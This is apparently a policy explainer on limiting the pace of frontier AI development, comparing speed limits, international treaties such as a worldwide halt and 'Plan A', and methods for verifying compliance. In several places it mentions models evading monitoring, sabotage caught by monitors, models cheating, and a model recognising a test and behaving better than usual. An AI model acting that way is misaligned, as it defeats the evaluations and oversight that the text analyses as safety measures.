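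Larsen and colleagues think other kinds of limit would work better, but they still favour a loss limit as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models. A general index shows changes that loss misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup roughly coincided with companies starting to rely more on reinforcement learning.

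A limit based on the index might forbid using any model that scores above 190 until the developer had shown that its monitoring was good enough. But by the time anyone can measure the score, the model exists and somebody could steal it. A single average can also hide a dangerous skill. A model might score 180 overall and still be the best in the world at breaking into computers. Kaplan therefore wants separate tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

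### AI's share of the research

AI self-improvement is dangerous mainly when people no longer direct it, so a rule could limit the share of AI research done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

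Requiring people to do a minimum share of the work can limit the pace of development as well as preserve oversight. If a project would take people 100 days and they must still do 10 days' worth of the work, AI can make it at most ten times faster, however quick the AI is. If they must do only one day's worth, it can become up to a hundred times faster.

The rule works only if those ten days involve real judgement. A company could spend them signing off on work without judging it, or start many small human-led projects to improve its average. Anthropic's estimate also relies on ratings by its own models. Outsiders struggle to check such figures because the details are commercially valuable. When METR studied the acceleration at Anthropic, the company said its redactions protected information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

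### Time before use

Amodei's waiting period avoids most of these problems because it mainly requires knowing two dates: when training ended and when the model first helped with capability research. Under a 90-day rule, a model that finished training on 1 March could not help improve its successor until 30 May. In the meantime, the company could test the model, sell it or use it for safety research, and could continue capability research with older models.

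The dates can be unclear, since developers often keep training a model after it becomes useful. The rule would also apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might release a series of small upgrades, none of which triggers the wait. And if the company sold the model during the waiting period, the law would have to stop rivals from using it for their own research.

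In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates how much time different delays would gain. His median results come from the group's forecasting model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
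| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain, and they assume that developers apply the wait to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. He thinks Anthropic's six-week postponement of training delays progress by much less, perhaps two or three days, because the company's research continues. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the dangerous level. Even if each 14-day wait delayed progress by its full length, six of them would add only 12 weeks.

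A rule could also limit how long a company uses a model privately before outsiders get access. In November, according to 机器之心, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best public one. Forcing an earlier release would narrow that gap but also give criminals new capabilities sooner. Giving early access only to evaluators and people who repair software would carry less risk.

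### What the time is for

When an open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei opposed slowing down because he saw no good use for the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way. He writes that studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Amodei now thinks the models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. The models can work as agents, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how these behaviours arise and test ways to train them out. Anthropic plans to use its six-week delay to do this work and to protect its models against theft. Amodei also wants time for public debate about how society should use AI.

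This argument needs a stopping point. A better model will always be a better subject for research, so next year a developer could use the same reasoning to dismiss the current models as too primitive to learn from. Amodei would presumably answer that the important behaviours are already present, which was not true in 2023.

Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research now to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

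### Building the option first

The Institute for Progress (IFP) would prepare for pacing without starting it. Its report examines three claims behind the employees' statement. It finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but much weaker evidence about how much this speeds up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. In August, Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend, but Epoch's did not. Claude's record score on Epoch's index in November strengthened the case for acceleration, though it does not show how long the acceleration will last.

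IFP proposes an "if-then" version of pacing, in which the government would set a threshold for each dangerous kind of automated research. It would encourage a company to move staff and compute to other work only if the company crossed a threshold. Overall progress could still be much faster than today's.

Until then, IFP wants only measures that target serious and irreversible harms, hardly slow the spread of existing AI, are worthwhile even if the danger proves small, don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulator that is likely to misuse its powers. Its 23 recommendations fall into seven groups:

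| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Transparency (2) | Companies publish information on automated research; Congress requires reports on risks and incidents and protects whistleblowers |
| Government expertise (3) | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute; clearer roles for agencies; better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management (1) | The Center writes guidelines for rapid capability growth |
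| Verification technology (6) | A consortium with industry, hardware test sites, prizes, a fully verifiable data centre, research programmes, and ways to monitor foreign compute without permission |
| Resilience (2) | Stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats |
| American lead (7) | Tighter controls on chip-making equipment and on chips, tracking of chip sales, action against distillation, better protection of models, more electricity, and easier construction of data centres |
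| International cooperation (2) | Guidelines and verification work with China; joint work among national AI institutes |

None of these measures would slow an American developer now, and those on electricity and data centres could speed one up. That makes the package easier to support for someone who doubts the danger. However, IFP cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and setting up a consortium and building a verifiable data centre could take years. If those leaders are right, the government may need the option before it is ready. A waiting period of a few weeks could start sooner, because it needs less new technology.

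### Stored-up progress, leaks and exit rules

Suppose developers agree to stop lowering their pretraining loss for a year but keep looking for better algorithms. If they triple efficiency, they can use the whole gain in the first training run after the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raises the same problem. Progress can also jump when other limits end. A company that moved compute to safety research can move it back, and one that waited to use a strong model can start using it immediately.

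Larsen and colleagues reply that the extra year is still useful. Stored-up progress makes a limit harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time prevented. Developers could also lift the limit gradually. Four quarterly steps, each allowing a gain of about 32%, would spread the tripling over another year. Capping the compute for algorithm research would reduce the amount of progress stored up.

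That cap would also reduce leakage. Methods that a company has discovered but may not use are still worth stealing, because a developer outside the agreement could apply them at once. The longer the limit lasts, the more there is to steal. Amodei would respond with better security and tighter control of chip exports. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him backing three bills on chips for this purpose. These measures may protect a lead of some months, but they cannot stop outsiders from making the same discoveries independently.

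It is also unclear when the limits would end. Pachocki has not yet defined his milestone, and Larsen and colleagues point out that he names nobody to judge whether developers have reached it. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period but has not said what should lead the agency to shorten it. A rule for ending the limits might require a developer's monitors to catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts, on two successive models, in tests that an independent body designs and keeps secret.

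If researchers made no progress towards that standard, somebody would have to decide whether the limit should lapse or stay. Developers would want it to lapse unless a regulator justified renewing it. People who fear losing control of AI would want it to stay until developers met the standard. The parties need to settle this before the limit starts, because afterwards one side will already have what it wants and little reason to negotiate.

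## What international agreements have been proposed?

An agreement to limit the pace of AI development must also settle who takes part, who rules on disputes and what happens to violators. Several groups have drafted agreements that cover all of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the strictest, a worldwide halt. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China slow down together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would pause development only if audits found an unacceptable risk. An older idea is a joint laboratory, such as the Multinational AGI Consortium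 (MAGIC) that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States and China, then other countries | Signatory states | Signatory states |
| What they limit | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | How capable AI may become, and secrecy in AI research | Models above a compute threshold | Frontier development outside one laboratory |
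| Who decides | A council, at first only the United States and China | Each country for its own companies; governments bargain over the rest | A network of AI safety institutes | The consortium |
| Response to a breach or danger | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption of the project | Both sides lose their new data centres | The institutes can order a pause | Members ban rival projects |
| What ends the limits | Years of success in safety research | Convincing evidence that AI is safe, perhaps around 2040 | Audits that find the risk acceptable | Nothing; the laboratory itself builds stronger AI |
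| What members gain | Protection from superintelligence, and continued use of existing AI | Time, access to rivals' research and a share of the wealth | Assurance that rivals face the same audits | A share of the benefits |

### A worldwide halt

Under MIRI's draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would stay unrestricted. These limits are far below what it takes to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so no developer could legally train it again. People could keep using existing models.

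Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would pass the monitored threshold in about a week but need about two years to pass the forbidden one.

Better algorithms would shrink that margin, as they would for any limit on operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in three years the same 16 chips could do in four weeks what now takes them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

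Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research towards more capable general AI, though they dislike restricting science. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt, and monitored training runs could use only approved methods. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them and watch for breaches.

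An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly, although with only two, neither could outvote the other. Other countries would join for security and access to AI, or under threat of sanctions. If a country went ahead with a forbidden project, members could go beyond sanctions to "disrupt, slow, or impede" it, which could include sabotage or force. The agreement needs to cover other countries because a Chinese company might catch up only about six months after an American halt, and someone else might catch up a couple of years after both countries halted.

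The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in safety research, wide agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

During a halt, the world would also go without the benefits of better AI. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, as in the earlier calculation, a 20-year halt would mean 200 million more deaths. To be worthwhile, it would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points, without counting future generations. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance of extinction, and a halt that removed most of that danger would easily be worthwhile. If the chance is only 1%, even a halt that removed all of the danger would not be worthwhile on these figures.

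Scher and colleagues also concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspectors might learn secrets, and that governments could abuse their new power to track chips and researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse for freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave ten or fewer people in control of it.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues may also be getting out of date. It restricts the training of models but not their use. They say this is enough only until someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do a large part of AI research, after which governments would also need more invasive controls on use. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research.

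### Plan A, step by step

Plan A is a recommendation written as a story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as the forecasters think they would.

In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it shares many of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave it better off.

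According to the unofficial summary by hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, both countries would declare their AI chips, and all training would stop while they negotiate. They would then move the chips to sites that both can audit and jointly control the supply of new ones. Other countries would agree to the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. Existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still build the models, but they have to publish their methods. They don't release the models' parameters, because terrorists or secret projects could use them. Because the methods are public, companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants this. In an interview published by Rodriguez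 and Cox (2026), he says he fears a world in which a few chief executives, or one president, control "giant armies of supergeniuses".

The deal also has to be reversible, because the world will have many more chips if the deal fails. The two countries therefore put their new data centres where the other can easily reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending permission. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the new data centres and return to roughly the compute they had before. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

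In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. AI at this level is already enough to transform the economy. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the government pays everyone a dividend. Huge numbers of AI systems work on making a stronger successor safe. Because nobody fully trusts them yet, they work in sealed data centres while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

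Around 2040, the evidence convinces governments that their AI systems are safe. They give these systems final control of dangers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after. If the safety research has not succeeded by then, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Kokotajlo's team prefers this to a long halt mainly because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A long halt would also give covert projects more time, and better chips and algorithms could eventually let small groups build dangerous AI.

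The people who proposed Plan A don't expect governments to follow it. Their individual estimates of the chance range from 3% to 15%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. They also see a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, and defends the plan only as better than the alternatives.

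### Who settles a dispute?

Plan A has no global regulator, so the American and Chinese governments need some way to resolve disagreements. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company thinks it can build AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want to ban it because they can learn little from safety-testing a model that keeps changing afterward. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

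*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that this is only half an agreement. Trade treaties have dispute procedures so that the outcome doesn't depend entirely on who can make the worst threats. In Plan A, the outcome depends on what the scenario calls "bargaining clout". A government that puts much of its economy within a rival's reach will want to know what rules apply before either side starts destroying data centres.

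A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure the scenario should prescribe. He thinks open research and case-by-case bargaining would be a big improvement on the present, and he invited critics to suggest something better. His reply answers people who would prefer no deal, but it doesn't give negotiators the procedure they would need.

One possibility is to let either government suspend a new method by objecting to it, until the developer's safety case satisfies both governments. This gives both sides the same power and makes caution the default. But a government could also block a harmless method because the other country's companies had found it first. A neutral panel could overrule such objections if the two countries could agree on its members.

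### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

Plan A holds back software but lets the stock of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this could make a collapse of the deal more dangerous than if there had never been one. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI improve itself about five times as fast. Forethought applies this to the growth of compute in the scenario:

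| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of self-improvement | Time to make a year's progress at the 2030 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Destroying the new data centres would remove most of this danger, but only if it happened before the cheat had finished or copied its work elsewhere, and a delay of a few days could be too long.

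The threat is also hard to believe. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would discourage them from punishing a country that cheats. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own as well. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of both economies.

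Carrying out the threat would also put China further behind. In the scenario's 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Of the older chips that both keep in safe storage, China has 8% and the United States has 80%, so the US lead would grow from less than two to one to ten to one.

As with other threats of sabotage, governments might disagree about whether a rival had broken the rules, or one of them might use the threat for other purposes. In the LessWrong essay's hypothetical example, China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's, so China could gain from destroying both countries' data centres.

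Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the punishment automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone could intervene.

Forethought leans towards a different approach, in which governments would first ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. They could allow more chips later if necessary, but dismantling valuable data centres would be much harder. However, covert projects can steal software more easily than hardware, and more efficient AI may reason in ways that people cannot read. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

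### What each government would give up

Plan A offers China access to American research, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing would make the plan unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept the United States well ahead would be unacceptable to China, which would see it as containment. Being able to verify that both sides are keeping their promises wouldn't make either deal acceptable to both.

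Friedman also thinks the scenario gives the United States and China each other's strengths. In it, an American president reorganises private companies and data centres with little resistance from Congress or the courts, and China opens sensitive research to outsiders, which would weaken the Communist Party's control. Canada and Mongolia agree to host data centres placed there because a foreign power could attack them.

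*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the present course is terrible for China and that its leaders will realise this as American AI improves. This assumes that China stays behind. One of the response's authors concedes on LessWrong that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign, though the United States would have more. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* accepts that a bargain will be hard to find but points out that peace treaties often contain concessions that seemed impossible until the parties signed them. Still, if the plan depends on leaders changing their minds in this way, its timing can't be predicted.

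Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, worries more about the power of the state. Under Plan A, inspectors would attach monitoring devices to the data centres that run most of the world's AI, and a government could use these against its own citizens. The authors reply that the American government can already look inside data centres, and that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see how companies train their models too. But a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the government now has to demand such records from companies, whereas Plan A would give it direct access through the hardware. The scenario promises privacy for some AI use but sets no penalty for a government that breaks the promise. One of the authors says the plan would still work if much more AI use were private.

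The schedule is another weakness. Plan A's deal begins in 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every forecaster expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. If they are right, the two governments would start negotiating after the change the deal was meant to control. The monitoring equipment alone would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten.

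Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For example, a law could require developers to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that such a law would also slow Chinese developers to the extent that they depend on American progress.

### Audits that can stop development

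The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let developers continue unless the risk was unacceptable. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development. Several countries already have such institutes, so parts of this treaty could start sooner than Plan A.

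Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals and found little agreement on the threshold. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. That is a 10,000-fold difference, equivalent to more than eight years of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Negotiators would also have to keep changing the figure. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, but Heim and Koessler think a threshold may need revision every couple of months, which technical staff could manage more easily than diplomats.

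The treaty's effect would depend heavily on whether the institutes had to prove that a model is dangerous or developers had to prove that it is safe. Current tests can seldom prove either. The institutes could therefore seldom order a pause if the burden of proof were on them, and the treaty could allow almost everything. If the burden were on developers, hardly any frontier model could continue, and the treaty could come close to MIRI's halt.

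Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, would first identify what evidence would persuade policymakers to act, then design tests to produce it. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help, which would be more convincing than a written test but slower.

The institutes would need new powers too. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. Congress might let the American institute pause an American company, but it would probably be much less willing to give that power to a network that includes foreign governments.

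### A joint laboratory

MAGIC would end the race by allowing only one developer, a secure laboratory that would share the benefits of its work among MAGIC's members. The members would ban frontier development everywhere else. Miotti and Wasil would let only the laboratory use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, while MIRI would ban all training above that threshold. Some designs also limit the laboratory. Bilge would let a joint laboratory train models with more than 10²³ operations but forbid anyone to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

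MAGIC does not work out how members would enforce the ban or why governments would accept it. A more recent idea from Forethought would need less agreement, because only a coalition of democracies would build AGI together. Forethought has suggested modeling the coalition on Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment. The United States started with a 61% share, and the Soviet Union stayed out.

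Weighted votes might make a joint project acceptable to an American government that would never agree to an equal say. But they also weaken Forethought's main argument for the project, that several democracies would keep each other in check, because a member with a majority of the votes can outvote all the others. Requiring the largest member to get the consent of some partners for decisions such as using the AI for military purposes would give those partners a check on that member, but it would also give that member less reason to join.

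Better voting rules would not remove the other dangers of a single project, such as secret loyalties. A project without China would also leave the most important international rivalry in place.

A joint laboratory could follow a halt instead of replacing it. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. During the halt, governments could develop the laboratory's voting rules and security without rushing.

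### Which fears explain the differences?

All these designs identify dangerous projects by their compute, since large training runs need many chips. None of them relies on developers' own assurances, and all allow less dangerous AI. They differ mainly because they are meant to prevent different harms.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both take the risk of human extinction seriously but disagree about whether AI can help prevent it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project doubts that human researchers alone could make superintelligence safe in ten years. He thinks they might do it in a few years with the help of huge numbers of trustworthy AI systems doing research. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who work with such systems to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He thinks raising the cap on AI capabilities to expert level adds danger without adding much reliable knowledge.

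They also disagree about how long a deal can last. hardlyworking1 quotes the team behind the scenario as saying that a halt is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would do little for safety, while Plan A is better if the deal is likely to break down and more capable AI would help. Someone who expects cooperation to last only ten years has good reason to use those years for research. If it could last fifty, there would be much less reason to take the risk.

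The Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes sense if auditors can recognise danger in time. Scher and colleagues don't think they can, so they would set a low limit in advance. A joint laboratory suits people who fear the race more than a monopoly. Plan A keeps many developers, which suits people who fear both. Forethought prefers democracies because it also fears that a dictatorship might win. It objects to Plan A for the same reason, since China would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed.

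Governments might be able to start with one design and switch to another. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full halt. But by then the world would have far more chips and many more companies near the frontier, so a halt would be harder to enforce. Starting with a halt would avoid that problem, but leaders would have to accept it before seeing the evidence.

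## How could each party check that the others comply?

A country that signed any of these agreements could cheat by misreporting what it does in its declared data centres or by doing forbidden work on chips it never declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two matching tasks. For declared computing, inspectors confirm that a model came from the data, code and computing power its developer reported, and that it has the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, they confirm that the operators of known data centres have accounted for all their use and that nobody is running a hidden data centre.

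Checking the models a country declares doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find the ones it hides. American inspectors might find that all 40 models China had declared were within the limits, but miss a 41st that it hadn't declared.

### Why checks start with chips

Only a few companies, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, can design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. This makes the chips easier to track than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Large projects also need many chips in one place. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

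Satellites and electricity records can help find a site that large. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would rely more on tracking the chips themselves. Developers are learning to spread a training run over many data centres, each of which could be small enough to escape notice. If inspectors know where every chip went after it left the factory, the way owners arrange their chips matters less.

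### What each check can show

| Check | Evidence | Secrets at risk | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | How many chips each maker sold, and to whom | Customers and orders | Partly; smuggled chips are missing |
| Site declarations | Where a country says its chips are and what they do | The size and location of its computing | Needs no new technology, but needs an agreement |
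| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Equipment and layout | Yes, if the host allows access |
| Monitoring of workloads | Whether chips did the declared work | Possibly code, data and whole models | Mostly still in development |
| Evaluation of models | What a model can do | The model, or the tests | Yes, but not securely enough between rival states |
| Interviews and staff reports | Hidden projects and false records | Anything the staff know | Yes, with uncertain results |
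| National intelligence | Possible breaches of any kind | The methods of the agency that collects it | Yes, with uncertain results |

**Supply-chain records.** Chipmakers' sales records are the natural place to start, but smuggling leaves gaps in them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports from six news outlets that tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips were smuggled in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough for fewer than 300 chips at the H100 order's price per chip. If the press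 reports are right, investigators have documented only a tiny part of the trade.

An agreement would make this easier, because both governments could order sellers to disclose their sales records. But an agreement alone would not locate chips that have already disappeared. Buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to keep quiet, so governments could offer an amnesty to those who declare their chips before a deadline.

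**Declarations and inspections.** Inspectors could start work as soon as a country let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A reply within 10 milliseconds would put the chip less than 1,500 km from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This gives away less information than a visit does, but it needs new or modified chips and strong protection for the secret key each chip uses to identify itself. Neither method shows what the chips are doing.

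**Monitoring of workloads.** Inspectors can check what a site's chips are used for by keeping accounts of computing time. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 remain unexplained, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 3 million. But ten such sites could have done the run together, or one site could have done it over ten months, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country and over time.

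The parties could confirm declared work by repeating a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. If 5% of the declared tasks were false and inspectors repeated 60 chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false task. They would also have to recognise it as false, which is hard because an honest repetition doesn't always give exactly the same output.

Baker and colleagues describe several ways to collect the evidence. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Some versions of both could be added to existing data centres. Security features inside the chips could give the most detailed record, but each side would have to trust hardware that its rival might have designed or made.

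Scher and Thiergart also consider limiting what chips can do instead of watching them. For example, the chips in a group of 128 could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send answers to customers but not to exchange the much larger updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors could confirm the limit without seeing any code.

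Taps expose much more, potentially including the models themselves. The usual solution is to analyse the data inside a sealed cluster that reports only whether the work matched the declaration. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a post about a workshop on verification, lists moving confidential information into such a cluster as a key challenge. The new equipment must also not give a rival's hackers another way in.

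Monitoring could also expose customers' secrets. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, only systems running on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide would come with a guarantee under Plan A that nobody keeps a record of people's conversations with AI. Computing beyond that amount would come with weaker privacy or none. Limiting taps to sites that train models would protect most users, but inspectors would then need another way to confirm that the sites serving customers weren't training anything.

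**Evaluation of models.** A developer could comply with every limit on computing and still build a model that fails an agreed safety test. Inspectors therefore need to test the model and confirm that it is the one the developer uses. They can confirm this by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a model's parameters that change if the parameters do. The test can run in a sealed area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so neither the developer nor the tester has to reveal secrets. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. Even on a perfectly secure chip, the test would mislead inspectors if the model recognised it and behaved better than usual.

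**Interviews and staff reports.** People can reveal things that no sensor measures, such as an order to falsify the accounts. How well this works depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 people know. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is doubtful where the state watches its researchers closely.

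The agreement therefore needs to protect people who report violations. Otherwise, an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret project might be prosecuted for espionage. Each government could promise to let staff speak privately to inspectors about a narrow list of subjects. Inspectors could interview many employees so that nobody knew who had provided the information. Baker and colleagues add that better lie-detection technology might make interviews more reliable, but that governments could abuse it.

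### How soon could the tools be ready?

Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for preparing Plan A's monitoring technology. The AI Futures Project's own verification plan is the source of this estimate, which nobody has tested by building the whole system. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing dedicated hardware. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run, but warn that states could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers solve a long list of problems.

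That effort has hardly begun. The roughly 40 people at the verification workshop agreed on most of a basic design but were still planning small demonstrations. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment is that core work on physical inspections, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. One or two years is therefore a guess about how long the work would take from the start of a well-funded programme, rather than from today.

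Both sides also have to trust the tools. An American device in a Chinese data centre would look like a spying device, however well it worked. The workshop's participants found almost no researchers in mainland China working on verification for treaties. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is an encouraging exception, with both Chinese and Western authors. It calls for research and testing that both countries can trust, and cautions that some of the available methods are more mature than others. If engineers from both countries designed the equipment together and each side could take apart randomly chosen units, neither would have to take the other's word that a device did only what it should.

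### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and sales records would reveal many of the other chips. This estimate comes from modelling, and no government has tried such a count. A commenter on *additional research for plan a* quotes a more detailed estimate from the project, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. Under those assumptions, the project sees an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a breach. The project admits to "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, and its members had different intuitions about them.

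If the world had 20 million chips and inspectors missed only 1.5% of them, 300,000 would stay hidden. If these were H100s running at half their top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about eight days. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any larger run, so a covert project of this size might train a frontier model if it had the necessary algorithms and data.

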